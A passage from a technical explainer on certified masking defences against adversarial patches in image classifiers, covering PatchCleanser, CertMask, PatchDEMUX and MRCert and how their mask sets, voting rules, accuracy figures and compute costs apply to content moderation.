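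P is a grid with 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. M is a grid with 0 where the mask hides the picture and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids position by position. The product is zero everywhere only if the mask hides the whole patch.

Xiang and colleagues give a simple recipe for such a set. If the image is n pixels wide, the patch is p pixels wide and the defender wants k masks along each axis, then the stride s (the distance from the start of one mask to the start of the next) and the mask's side m are:

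s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

The first mask starts at one edge of the image, and each later mask starts s pixels after the previous one, except the last, which sits flush against the opposite edge.

To prove that this covers every position, take a single row of pixels numbered from 0 to n − 1. A patch can start anywhere from 0 to n − p, so there are n − p + 1 possible starts. A mask that starts at i ends at i + m − 1. It hides the whole patch if the patch starts at i or later and ends no later than the mask. The patch ends p − 1 pixels after its own start, so its latest allowed start is i + m − p, which equals i + s − 1. Each mask therefore takes care of exactly s starts:

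i, i + 1, …, i + s − 1

The next mask starts at i + s, the first patch start that the previous mask does not handle, so there is no gap. The last mask starts at n − m and handles patch starts up to n − m + s − 1, which equals n − p, the last possible start. Rounding the stride up ensures that k masks are enough, because k × s is then at least n − p + 1.

For a two-dimensional picture, the defender uses the same starts horizontally and vertically and makes one mask for every combination, which gives k × k masks. At least one horizontal start covers the patch's width and at least one vertical start covers its height, so the mask that combines them hides the whole patch.

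### A worked example

A square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a square picture 224 pixels wide. The patch has 224 − 32 + 1 = 193 possible starting positions along each axis. With six masks per axis, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. The masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which gives 36 masks in total. For example, a patch that starts at pixel 70 ends at 101, so the mask running from 66 to 129 covers it along that axis.

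With three masks per axis, the stride is 65, the mask's side is 96 and the starts are 0, 65 and 128. This takes only nine masks, but each hides more than twice as much of the picture. The table adds two larger patches.

| Patch side | Share of picture | Masks in the set | Stride | Mask side | Share hidden by one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2% | 36 | 33 | 64 | 8% |
| 32 | 2% | 9 | 65 | 96 | 18% |
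| 64 | 8% | 36 | 27 | 90 | 16% |
| 112 | 25% | 36 | 19 | 130 | 34% |

Using more masks allows each one to be smaller, which hides less evidence but requires more classifier runs. Twelve masks per axis would reduce the side from 64 to 48 pixels and the hidden share of the image to under 5%, but would require 144 masks. A mask can't be smaller than the patch, and masks exactly that size would have to start at every possible position, which takes 193 × 193 = 37,249 of them.

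Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, measured the certified robust accuracy of a vision transformer against patches covering 3% of the picture. Certified robust accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which a proof guarantees the right answer against every patch within the stated limits. On ImageNet, it was 52.5% with nine masks and 58.1% with 36.

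*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds the set differently, by considering where the centre of the patch can be. A 64-pixel mask hides a 32-pixel patch if the patch's centre lies in the mask's inner 32 by 32 square. Seven of these squares fit across the picture in each direction, so the set needs 49 masks. PatchCleanser's formula needs only 36 because the centre of a complete patch can never lie right at the edge of the picture. CertMask's advantage is that it can guarantee that several different masks hide each patch. Covering every position four times would take 196 masks and give the defender four patch-free copies to compare instead of one.

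### Patches that do not fit the masks

The masks are guaranteed to cover a patch only if it is no larger than the defender planned for. If the patch is 40 pixels wide and the defender uses the 36 masks designed for 32-pixel patches, each mask fully hides the patch at 25 starting positions along an axis instead of 33. The six mask positions along that axis therefore cover 150 of the 185 possible starting positions. In two dimensions, the masks fully hide the patch at about 66% of positions, and an evader who knows the masks can choose one of the others.

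Defenders should therefore plan for a larger patch than they expect. Xiang and colleagues found that designing masks for a patch with up to four times the real area hardly changed accuracy on unaltered images but gradually lowered certified robust accuracy. Certified robust accuracy fell steeply when the patch itself was larger, from 62.1% on ImageNet for a patch 32 pixels wide to 46.1% at 64 pixels and 20.5% at 112 pixels.

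A patch's shape matters as well as its area. A caption bar across the whole picture cannot fit inside a 64-pixel square, however thin it is. Xiang and colleagues showed that rectangles of six different shapes, from 5 by 224 pixels to 224 by 5, are enough to cover any rectangle with 1% of the picture's area. On 500 ImageNet images, preparing for all those shapes lowered certified robust accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%.

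Defending against two separate patches requires every pair of masks. A set of 36 masks has 630 pairs of different masks, plus 36 cases in which both patches fit under the same mask, for a total of 666 combinations. Certified robust accuracy was 63.2% against a single patch of 2% but 45.8% against two patches of 1% each, so an evader gains a lot by splitting the same number of pixels between two patches.

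The scrolling comments in Chen and colleagues' attack break several assumptions because there are several comments, each is long and thin, and they move. A classifier that examines one frame at a time needs masks only for the comments' positions in that frame. If a video model processes many frames together, a fixed mask has to cover the whole band each comment passes through. A corner logo is easier to mask because it stays in one place.

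Even so, when Tang, Cao and colleagues adapted PatchCleanser to video, their logos succeeded in 42% to 61% of attempts, averaged as before. On Kinetics-400, the success rate fell from 68.0% to 46.5% against one model, but only from 64.0% to 61.0% against the other. The masks may have been too small for some of the logos, or the models may have misclassified videos with a part missing. A defender with a result like this should check both possibilities, because larger masks solve the first problem but make the second worse.

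### Hiding a small region or keeping only a small region

Another family of defences shows the classifier only a small piece of the picture at a time and takes the majority answer. The best-known version is called derandomised smoothing because it uses a fixed list of views, whereas an earlier smoothing method averaged a model's answers over random changes to the input.

Suppose each view keeps a vertical strip 20 pixels wide and blanks out the rest. A strip can start at any of the image's 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge, so there are 224 views. A patch 32 pixels wide appears in 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 of them, and the other 173 don't contain any of it. The evader can therefore control at most 23% of the votes, however powerful the patch is.

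Masks that hide a small region, by contrast, leave at least part of the patch visible in most copies. For most patch positions, only one of the 36 masks covers the whole patch, and never more than four do. The classifier may get all the other copies wrong, so a simple majority vote would fail. But the patch-free copy still contains 92% of the picture, compared with 9% in a strip.

| | Hide a small region | Keep a small region |
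|---|---|---|
| Views in the example | 36 | 224 |
| Views without any of the patch | 1 to 4 | 173 |
| Share of the picture in each view | 92% | 9% |

The lack of context lowers accuracy. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, derandomised smoothing classified 44.4% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and its certified robust accuracy against a 2% patch was 14.0%. PatchCleanser reached 83.9% and 62.1%, partly because it used a stronger model. Saha and colleagues list a defence that applies the keep-a-piece approach to a vision transformer, which reached 73.2% and 38.2%. When both defences use a vision transformer, hiding a small region still scores about 10 points higher on unaltered images and more than 20 points higher in certified robust accuracy. Zhou and colleagues likewise name lost accuracy on unaltered images as the main weakness of smoothing.

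Keeping only small pieces suits moderation even less than these tests suggest. A strip may show an arm but not the knife it is holding. If a small weapon appears in only 30 of 224 views, the classifier will correctly label most views as containing no weapon, and the harmful picture will pass the majority vote. Overlapping tiles, suggested earlier for finding small corner clips, also keep only part of the picture, but a single "unsafe" tile is enough to prompt a closer look.

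### When a mask hides the harmful content

The covering property holds for any region of the right size, whether it contains a patch or the harmful content itself. If the harmful content fits inside a 32 by 32 pixel square, at least one of the 36 masks hides it completely, and a classifier that labels that masked image "safe" is correct about the input it received. In a square photograph 4,000 pixels wide, the 32-pixel square corresponds to one about 570 pixels wide, so a mask can hide a clearly visible symbol or weapon.

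If a harmful clip fills the bottom-right 48 by 48 pixels of a frame, one of the 36 masks hides it entirely, two hide 42% of it and one hides 17%. The other 32 leave it fully visible, so the masking is a danger mainly for rules that require every masked copy to get the same label.

A 64-pixel mask that hides a 32-pixel patch also hides another 32 pixels of width and height, split in some proportion between opposite sides of the patch. An evader who puts the patch next to small harmful content can make the same mask hide both. If the patch is in the opposite corner from the content, the copy with the patch masked still shows all of the harmful content.

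Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, found an extreme case in traffic signs, whose meaning often depends on a small central symbol. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same with the digits hidden. The researchers used 36 masks designed for a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. An ordinarily trained classifier made about 3% errors with a mask near the border, but 50% to 59% with each of the four masks over the centre. Certified robust accuracy was only 1.7% for a small network and 4.8% for a larger one, and the small network certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test.

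Xiang and colleagues found that certified robust accuracy was generally higher for large objects, but also varied widely between kinds of object. They could certify every image of a hamster but only 4% of the images of an Appenzeller, a breed of dog. A likely reason is that similar breeds differ in small details, which one mask can hide even when the dog fills the picture. Moderation policies also contain such distinctions, for example between a toy gun and a real one.

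### Training on masked images

Cutout, a technique from 2017, hides random squares in the training pictures but keeps the correct labels, so the classifier learns to use the evidence that remains. Xiang and colleagues trained their models with two such squares in each picture. The table shows certified robust accuracy with and without this training, for patches covering 2% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other test sets.

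| Test set | Model | Ordinary training | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | ResNet | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | ResNet | 39.4% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet | 0.9% | 65.3% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 18.4% | 71.7% |

The gains were largest for house numbers, where the middle digit alone determines the correct label. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same or rose. The vision transformer did better than ResNet even with ordinary training, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to its greater tolerance of missing pixels. A defender who cannot retrain a classifier should therefore at least compare how well the available models handle masked images.

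Random squares often miss the part of the picture that matters. Saha and colleagues developed Greedy Cutout, which applies every mask to a training picture, keeps the one that produces the largest error, and then repeats the search for a second mask. Testing all pairs from a set of 36 masks would take 666 forward passes for each training picture. The two-step search takes 71, and a version that starts with larger masks takes 26. These passes occur only in training, so checking an upload takes no extra compute.

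With 36 masks and patches covering 3% of the image, the 26-pass version raised the vision transformer's certified robust accuracy on ImageNet from 58.1% to 62.3%. ResNet's rose from 50.9% to 56.6%, and from 55.5% to 67.5% on images of house numbers with 2.4% patches. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell only slightly, from 83.1% to 82.0% for the vision transformer and by 0.3 points for ResNet. Better training can also replace many of the masks. With only nine, the vision transformer trained this way reached 57.7% certified robust accuracy, nearly as much as ordinary Cutout achieved with 36.

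Training on difficult masks seems to matter more than training on the defence's own masks. A ResNet that Saha and colleagues trained on randomly chosen masks from the defence's set scored 50.3% on ImageNet, slightly below one trained with ordinary Cutout. Saxena and colleagues also trained on random pairs of the defence's masks, but chose masks away from the border more often. In the larger network, this raised certified robust accuracy for traffic signs from 4.8% with no masked training to 60.0%. However, ordinary Cutout produced a similar gain on house numbers, so the study doesn't show that its choice of masks was necessary.

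The traffic-sign study also found that masking slightly reduced accuracy on patched signs when the classifier had not been trained on masked signs. The larger network classified 76.6% of patched signs correctly without any defence and 74.6% with masking. After training on masked signs, the defended network reached 85.7%, but the researchers had designed the patches against the classifier alone, so an adaptive attack might lower that figure. The training reduced the defended network's accuracy on unaltered signs from 96.1% to 93.7%.

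Training labels need more care in moderation than in these tests. If a mask hides the only weapon in a picture and the label remains "unsafe", the model learns to treat the surrounding street or kitchen as a sign of violence, which would probably cause false positives. Greedy Cutout makes this more likely, because a mask that removes all the evidence usually produces the largest error. A developer can reduce the problem by marking the harmful region in each training picture and leaving out any copy in which the mask covers most of that region.

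The mask's appearance can also mislead the model. Uploaders often put black bars over parts of explicit photographs, so a moderation classifier may have learned to associate dark rectangles with sexual content. Xiang and colleagues suggest using coloured masks when a classifier might mistake the mask for part of the picture, and training the classifier further to tell the two apart. A simple test is to apply all 36 masks to a few thousand harmless pictures and measure how often a mask alone changes the classification to "unsafe".

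## Combining the answers from the masked copies

### Why a majority vote fails

A covering mask set guarantees that at least one masked copy contains no part of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which one. With 36 masks, the classifier gives 36 answers, and the defender needs a rule for combining them into one decision.

A majority vote fails because most copies still show the patch. In the example with 36 masks and a 32-pixel patch that starts at pixel 70 along both axes, one mask hides the patch completely, eight hide part of it and 27 don't touch it. Wherever the patch is, at least 20 of the 36 copies show all of it, which is a majority. If the patch fools the classifier in those copies, the majority answer is "safe".

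Trusting the minority doesn't work either. A violent photograph with a successful patch may produce 35 answers of "safe" and one of "unsafe". A harmless photograph may produce the same answers if one mask looks like a censor's bar. A rule that only counts answers treats the two pictures alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The defender can collect more evidence or decide which mistake is worse.

### Double masking on a small example

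PatchCleanser collects more evidence by adding a second mask. Xiang and colleagues reason that once a mask has hidden the patch, hiding another part of the picture should rarely change the answer. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide it, and the answer will probably change.

Suppose a defense uses four masks, each 128 pixels wide and placed in one corner of the picture: A at the top left, B at the top right, C at the bottom left and D at the bottom right. At least one of them hides a 32-pixel patch wherever it is placed. An evader puts such a patch near the top right corner of a violent photograph, where only B hides it. The classifier labels copies A and C "safe", copy B "violent" and copy D "sexual".

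If all four answers had agreed, PatchCleanser would have returned that label and stopped. Here "safe" has the most votes, so PatchCleanser tests the two copies that disagree with it, B and D. It adds each of the four masks to them in turn:

| Copy tested | Mask A added | Mask B added | Mask C added | Mask D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | violent | violent | violent | violent |
| D | safe | violent | sexual | sexual |

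In the row for D, adding mask B hides the patch and changes the answer to "violent". The four answers in that row disagree, so PatchCleanser discards copy D. The answers in the row for B all agree, so PatchCleanser returns "violent", although only one of the four original copies gave that answer.

If every disagreeing copy fails this test, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. Suppose a weaker patch in the same place fools the classifier only in copy C, so the majority label is "violent". Adding mask B to copy C hides the patch and changes the answer from "safe" to "violent", so PatchCleanser discards C and returns "violent".

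### Why double masking guarantees the right label

The guarantee depends on a property of the image before anyone adds a patch. Let x be that image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The classifier has two-mask correctness on x if, for every pair of masks M₁ and M₂ in the set,

f(x ⊙ M₁ ⊙ M₂) = y

Two-mask correctness also requires the classifier to label x correctly under each mask alone, because M₁ and M₂ can be the same mask. Xiang and colleagues prove that if at least one mask fully covers each allowed patch and the classifier has two-mask correctness on x, double masking returns the correct label y for every patched version of x.

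Let x be the clean image and x′ the patched image. The proof relies on the fact that if a mask M hides the whole patch, then x′ ⊙ M = x ⊙ M, because the two images differ only inside the patch. The classifier therefore gives the same answer as it would without the patch. PatchCleanser can return a label in three situations, and the label is correct in each.

If all the one-mask answers agree, they must agree on y, because at least one mask hides the patch and produces the answer y.

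PatchCleanser returns the label of a disagreeing copy only if all the answers in that copy's row agree. Whatever the first mask was, one of the second masks hides the patch, and the classifier's answer for that two-mask copy is y. Every answer in the row must therefore be y.

Finally, suppose PatchCleanser returns a wrong majority label. The copy whose mask hides the patch got the label y, so it disagreed with the majority and PatchCleanser tested it. Every copy in its row is free of the patch, so they all got the label y, and PatchCleanser would already have returned y instead of the majority label. The majority label must therefore be right.

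The proof holds regardless of what the patch looks like or what the evader knows, so it covers adaptive attacks too. But the defender can check the condition only on test images with known labels and no patch. The share of these images that meet it is the certified robust accuracy. Actual attacks usually do less damage than the proof allows for. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, PatchCleanser's certified robust accuracy was 63.6%, but it classified 77.2% correctly under one attack and 69.9% under a stronger one.

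Xiang and colleagues also describe a quicker variant called challenger masking. It picks two copies with different answers, a current candidate and a challenger, then applies both masks at once and runs the classifier again. If the new answer matches the challenger's, the challenger replaces the candidate; otherwise, the challenger is eliminated. This continues until only one label remains. Under two-mask correctness, a copy whose mask hides the patch is never eliminated, because the combined copy is also patch-free and produces the correct label. The certified robust accuracy is therefore the same as for double masking. Accuracy on unaltered images is slightly lower, because a wrong answer is more likely to match one two-mask result than a whole row of them.

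### PatchCleanser's accuracy since 2022

In 2022, Xiang and colleagues reported that a vision transformer with their defence classified unaltered ImageNet pictures with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the same model without a defence. Against a patch covering 2% of the image, its certified robust accuracy was 62.1%, more than twice the 26.0% of the best earlier method in their tests.

In 2023, Saha and colleagues kept the double masking but trained the classifier with Greedy Cutout, which, as described earlier, searches for the most damaging masks. The table compares the two versions for a vision transformer with 36 masks. The patch covers 2% of the picture for ImageNet and ImageNette and 2.4% for the other datasets.

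| Test set | Number of labels | 2022, unaltered images | 2022, certified | 2023, unaltered images | 2023, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette (easily distinguished objects) | 10 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7% | 89.1% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 97.1% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 92.7% | 69.2% | 92.1% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 83.9% | 62.1% | 82.0% | 63.1% |

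Better training helped least on ImageNet, where it raised certified robust accuracy by one point but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by almost two. Having few labels doesn't ensure high certified robust accuracy. ImageNette and SVHN both have ten labels, but SVHN scores more than 20 points lower because a mask can easily hide the part of a digit that distinguishes it from another.

Not all newer methods have improved on these figures. Zhou and colleagues tested PatchCURE, a 2024 successor to PatchCleanser designed to run faster, on ImageNet with 32-pixel patches. It classified 81.4% of unaltered pictures correctly and had a certified robust accuracy of 53.4%.

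These tests used images of everyday objects, animals and digits, not moderation datasets, so they don't show what share of violent or sexual images a platform could certify.

### A one-sided rule for moderation

Double masking can discard a correct "harmful" label when a second mask hides the harmful content, and this weakness matters more in moderation than in these tests. In the earlier example of a harmful clip in the bottom-right 48 by 48 pixels of a frame, suppose an evader puts a patch in the top left corner. One of the 36 masks hides the patch, and the classifier flags that copy. PatchCleanser then adds each of the other masks to that copy in turn. One of them hides the clip, so the classifier labels the result "safe". Because the labels no longer all match, PatchCleanser discards the correct label. If the patch has fooled the classifier in most of the other copies, the final label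 is "safe".

Harmful content that a single mask can hide fails two-mask correctness, so double masking gives no guarantee for it, wherever the patch is.

Double masking treats all labels alike, so it also has to stop patches that make a harmless picture look harmful, even though evaders rarely want that effect. A platform that mainly needs to prevent harmful uploads from being classified as safe can use a simpler rule and flag an upload if the classifier flags any masked copy.

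The guarantee takes only a few steps to derive. Suppose that, before the evader adds a patch, the classifier flags the harmful image x under every single mask:

f(x ⊙ M) = unsafe, for every mask M in the set

The evader then adds a patch to x, producing x′. At least one mask M hides the patch, so x′ ⊙ M = x ⊙ M, and the classifier flags that copy. The evader may control the other 35 answers, but "safe" answers don't count under the rule, so no patch within the planned size can defeat it.

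This is derived from the covering property and is not a published result. The papers on PatchCleanser, CertMask, PatchDEMUX and MRCert don't test it, so its catch rate on harmful images is unknown. Its condition is easier to meet than two-mask correctness, though, because the harmful content has to stay recognisable under one mask instead of two. Two masks that don't overlap hide about 16% of the picture, and one hides 8%.

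The rule also gives partial protection when one mask hides the harmful content. In the corner-clip example, suppose the classifier flags every copy except the one in which the clip is completely hidden. The evader then has to put the patch where only that mask can hide the patch. This leaves 28 × 28 = 784 of the 37,249 possible positions, or about 2%. In all of these positions, the patch covers at least 19% of the clip, so it also hides part of the clip from viewers.

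The closest published method is Minority Reports, a 2020 defence that raises an alert when masked copies disagree. Xiang and colleagues consider it weaker than PatchCleanser because an attacker can trigger alerts constantly, leaving the system without a label. That could be a serious failure in a self-driving car, but a platform can use an alert to hold a harmful upload for review. With only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", flagging an upload when any copy is flagged has the same effect as treating every disagreement between copies as "unsafe".

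Xiang and colleagues tested both defences with the same masks. Minority Reports reached a certified robust accuracy of up to 74.3% on ImageNet with a 2% patch, which means that for that share of pictures, no allowed patch could produce a wrong label without an alert. At settings where both defences classified about 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, both had a certified robust accuracy of around 60%. Detection can therefore reach a higher figure, but only if the defender accepts more errors or alerts on unaltered pictures.

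### The price in false positives

The one-sided rule gives the classifier 36 chances to flag a harmless picture by mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pictures under each mask. If the same pictures cause the mistake under every mask, the total false positive rate stays at 0.5%. If each mask causes mistakes on different pictures, the rates add up to 36 × 0.5% = 18%. If the mistakes were independent, the total would be:

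1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁶ ≈ 16.5%

A million harmless uploads would therefore produce between 5,000 and 180,000 wrong flags, or about 165,000 if the copies' errors are independent. The copies of one picture are mostly identical, so their errors are probably far from independent, and the true number may be well below 165,000. To measure it, a defender has to run all the masks on a large sample of harmless uploads.

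The platform can raise the score threshold for masked copies. To keep the total false positive rate at or below 0.5% even in the worst case, it would need a rate of about 0.014% per copy. But with a higher threshold, fewer harmful images would be flagged under every mask, which is the condition for the guarantee.

Another option is to flag an upload only when at least k of its masked copies are flagged. If at least k masks hide each allowed patch, and the classifier flags the unpatched harmful image under every mask, then at least k copies of the patched image are flagged, so this rule has the same guarantee. If the platform requires only t flagged copies, with t less than k, the guarantee holds even if the classifier misses the harm in k − t of the k copies in which the mask hides the patch.

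In the earlier example, 196 masks hid every patch position four times. If each copy had an independent 0.5% chance of a false flag, a rule that needs only one flagged copy would wrongly flag 63% of harmless pictures, while a rule that needs four would wrongly flag only 1.7%. If the errors always occurred together, both rules would wrongly flag 0.5%. The four-copy rule could wrongly flag at most 24.5%, which would happen if every harmless picture with any flagged copies had exactly four.

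A flag from either rule is better used to start a closer check than to remove a post automatically. A platform could, for example, add second masks to the flagged copy, as PatchCleanser does, and treat the result as more certain if every answer is still "unsafe". It shouldn't release the upload just because one of these masks changes the answer, since that mask may have hidden the harmful content.

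### CertMask and the rule of exactly k

CertMask, published by Lyu and colleagues in November 2025, also hides every patch position k times, but it tries to recover the correct label rather than only flag the input. It uses one round of masking. If all the answers agree, CertMask returns the shared label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

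CertMask's reported results are much better than PatchCleanser's. With a vision transformer and a 2% patch on ImageNet, CertMask classified 84.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, and Lyu and colleagues report a certified robust accuracy of 75.5%. They used 48-pixel masks and k = 6, which by their formula requires 1,176 masked copies of each picture.

The paper's four theorems, proved in its supplement, establish when a mask hides a patch and how many masks are needed to hide every patch k times. None of them proves that the rule for combining the answers returns the correct label, and the rule can fail in a simple way.

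Suppose a violent picture has 196 masked copies and k = 4. If the patch fools the classifier in all 192 copies where any of it is visible, there are four answers of "violent" and 192 of "safe". CertMask returns "violent" because that label appears exactly four times. If the patch fails in one of those 192 copies, there are five answers of "violent" and 191 of "safe". No label appears exactly four times, so CertMask returns the majority label, "safe".

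A slightly less effective patch therefore defeats the defence. An evader who knows the rule can design a patch to do this, but it could also happen by accident, because a mask that hides most of a patch may stop it from working. Better accuracy on patch-free copies can't prevent this failure, because the extra correct answer comes from a copy in which the patch is still visible.

Changing "exactly k" to "at least k" is enough for one-sided moderation but not for general classification, where the wrong label may also appear at least k times. A harmful picture with a patch in one place and a harmless picture with a patch elsewhere can produce the same answers under the same masks. In one-sided moderation, this ambiguity doesn't matter because the platform flags both pictures.

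The 75.5% isn't directly comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%, which is backed by a proof. Lyu and colleagues don't describe their certification procedure in detail, but their figures look like the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under each individual mask. In tests with a 3% patch, their figure fell from 78.6% at k = 1 to 74.0% at k = 6, as expected if each additional mask position gave the classifier another chance to fail. If this interpretation is right, CertMask's results are encouraging for the one-sided rule, which requires the classifier to be correct under every one of those masks.

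Those tests also show why the k masks have to be different. When Lyu and colleagues used each mask six times in the same place, they got the same results as using it once, 82.0% on unaltered pictures and 78.6% certified. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, running it again on an identical copy adds no evidence.

### Several labels at once

Double masking chooses a single label, so it doesn't directly fit moderation classifiers that score each category separately because several may apply to one picture. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as its own yes-or-no question and applies a defence such as PatchCleanser to each one. The labels can share the masked copies, because one forward pass on a copy returns the answers for every label.

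For each test picture, PatchDEMUX counts the labels whose correct answers it can prove. It then assumes that an attacker changes all the others. This gives two figures that hold against every allowed patch:

certified recall = labels present and proved / all labels present

certified precision = labels present and proved / (labels present and proved + absent labels that an attacker might add)

Jacob and colleagues tested PatchDEMUX on MS-COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They report average precision, which summarises precision over the whole range of recall. Without a defence, the classifier scored 91.1% on unaltered pictures. With PatchDEMUX it scored 85.3%, and its certified average precision against a 2% patch was 44.9%. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, the corresponding figures were 96.1%, 92.6% and 56.0%.

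Certified precision on MS-COCO was 56.0% at 50% certified recall. At 75% recall it was only 26.4%, so in the worst case almost three out of four reported labels would be wrong. This worst case includes attacks that add false labels, which most evaders don't want. Still, MS-COCO scenes contain several objects, many of them small, so they resemble ordinary uploads more closely than pictures of a single large object do. Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap between normal and certified performance to masks that hide these small objects.

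PatchDEMUX improves the guarantee by using the fact that a single patch can't be in two places at once. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people. None of the three labels is safe from every patch, so the basic method certifies none of them. But the dog and bicycle labels are vulnerable to a patch at the bottom left, while the people label is vulnerable only to one near the top. At least one label therefore survives wherever the attacker puts the patch, so the certified recall is one in three instead of zero.

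To calculate this, PatchDEMUX lists the masks under which each label is vulnerable and finds the mask that appears on the most lists:

labels lost in the worst case = the largest number of labels vulnerable under any one mask

On MS-COCO, this raised certified average precision only from 41.8% to 44.9%. One reason is the weakness of double masking described earlier. If one mask can hide an object, every pair that includes that mask may fail, so PatchDEMUX must count the object's label as vulnerable everywhere.

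The one-sided rule should benefit more from the same idea. Suppose a picture contains a knife at the bottom left and a hateful symbol at the top right, and a different mask hides each one. A patch can suppress the knife only where the knife's mask alone covers the patch, and the same is true of the symbol and its mask. No position meets both conditions, so at least one violation is still flagged, and the picture is removed if either violation is enough for removal. This is also a derivation, and it assumes that the classifier flags each object in every masked copy except the one that hides it.

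### Certificates for live uploads

PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a test image with a known label and no patch. A platform doesn't know an upload's correct label or whether it contains a patch. It could check whether the classifier gives the same answer on every two-mask copy as on the unmasked upload, but this check can't certify uploads whose answers the defence had to correct. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a patch changes the classifier's answer on an image that would otherwise pass the check, the patched version always fails. Masking the patch restores the original answer, which differs from the answer on the unmasked upload.

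Zhou and colleagues' own method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at a time. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If the unmasked answer stays the same under every pair of masks, MRCert returns it.
2. Otherwise, it looks for one mask whose answer stays the same after adding any two more masks, and returns that answer. This mask has probably hidden a patch.
3. If it finds none, it looks for two different masks whose combined answer stays the same after adding any two more, in case the upload contains two patches.
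4. If that fails too, it returns the unmasked answer.

MRCert certifies an answer only if it passes a stricter check. If step 1 keeps the unmasked answer, that answer must also stay the same under every set of three masks. If step 2 corrects the answer, the answer under the chosen mask must stay the same when any three more masks are added. MRCert doesn't certify answers from the last two steps.

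The certificate proves that no further patch within the size limit could change the returned label. Replacing the evader's patch with the original pixels counts as such a patch, because it changes only that one region. MRCert would therefore give the original image the same label as the upload, even though the platform does not have the original.

The proof assumes that the upload is either unaltered or contains one patch no larger than the defender planned for. It doesn't apply if the evader has also perturbed the whole picture. It also doesn't prove that the label is correct. If the classifier would have missed the violence in the original photograph, MRCert can certify the label "safe" for the patched version.

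Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of the picture. MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the patched pictures that the undefended classifier got wrong. With 32-pixel patches, the figure was 24.8%. PatchCURE certified none of these pictures at either size, as expected from the proof.

These results are for particular attacks. MRCert is guaranteed to return the correct label with a certificate for 38.7% of pictures against any 16-pixel patch and 15.6% against any 32-pixel patch. When certificates were ignored, MRCert correctly classified 49.0% of the pictures attacked with 32-pixel patches, compared with 62.2% for PatchCURE.

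A platform that only wants to know whether a patch may have hidden something harmful can get a more limited assurance from the one-sided rule, which requires only single masks. If the classifier flags none of the 36 masked copies, the rule guarantees that the upload isn't a patched version of any image the classifier would have flagged under every mask. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful images that the classifier would have missed under at least one mask, such as those with a small weapon or symbol.

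## What masking costs and how to reduce it

### Counting forward passes

A platform that checks an image with 36 masks usually has to run its classifier 36 times instead of once. The one-sided rule, which flags an upload if the classifier flags any masked copy, never requires more than 36 runs. The platform can stop at the first flagged copy, but this saves little because nearly all uploads are harmless and need all 36 runs.

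Double masking can cost far more. It stops after 36 passes if all the copies get the same label. Otherwise, it adds every mask in turn to each copy that disagrees with the majority, which takes 36 more passes per disagreeing copy. With two labels, at most 18 copies can disagree, because a larger group would itself be the majority. The maximum is therefore:

36 + 18 × 36 = 684 passes

With many labels, every copy could get a different one. Then 35 copies would disagree with whichever label counts as the majority, bringing the total to its maximum of 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes.

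A defender can avoid some of this work by storing results, because applying masks A and B in either order gives the same image. This lowers the two-label maximum from 684 passes to 513. The defender can also stop testing a copy as soon as a second mask changes its label.

Few masked copies of an ordinary image disagree, so the average stays close to 36 passes. But an evader can force many more passes with a patch that misleads the classifier in about half of the copies. Somebody could also slow moderation down by uploading thousands of harmless pictures with such patches. A platform can limit the number of second-round passes, but it should hold for review any upload that reaches the limit, because evaders could otherwise use the limit to get past the defence.

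Challenger masking, the quicker variant described earlier, makes this attack much less useful. Each comparison takes one pass and eliminates one copy, so the second round needs at most 35 passes and the total never exceeds 71.

### Measured running times

Xiang and colleagues timed PatchCleanser with a vision transformer on a single graphics card, one picture at a time. The classifier alone took 16.7 milliseconds per picture. With 36 masks, the defence took 672.4 milliseconds, about 40 times as long. The slowdown is slightly greater than the number of masks, probably in part because some unaltered pictures needed a second round of masking.

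With only four masks, each hiding 33% of the picture instead of 8%, the time fell to 78.8 milliseconds. The main loss was in certified robust accuracy, which fell from 62.2% to 44.3%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell only from 83.8% to 82.7%.

Better training can recover much of this loss. Greedy Cutout with nine masks nearly matched the certified robust accuracy of ordinary Cutout with 36, with a quarter of the first-round passes. Saxena and colleagues point out that training on masked images leaves the double-masking procedure unchanged, so PatchCleanser's guarantee still applies.

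The masked copies don't depend on each other, so a platform can process them on several graphics cards at once. This shortens the wait for an answer, which is useful for live video, but the total computation stays the same.

### Masking features instead of pixels

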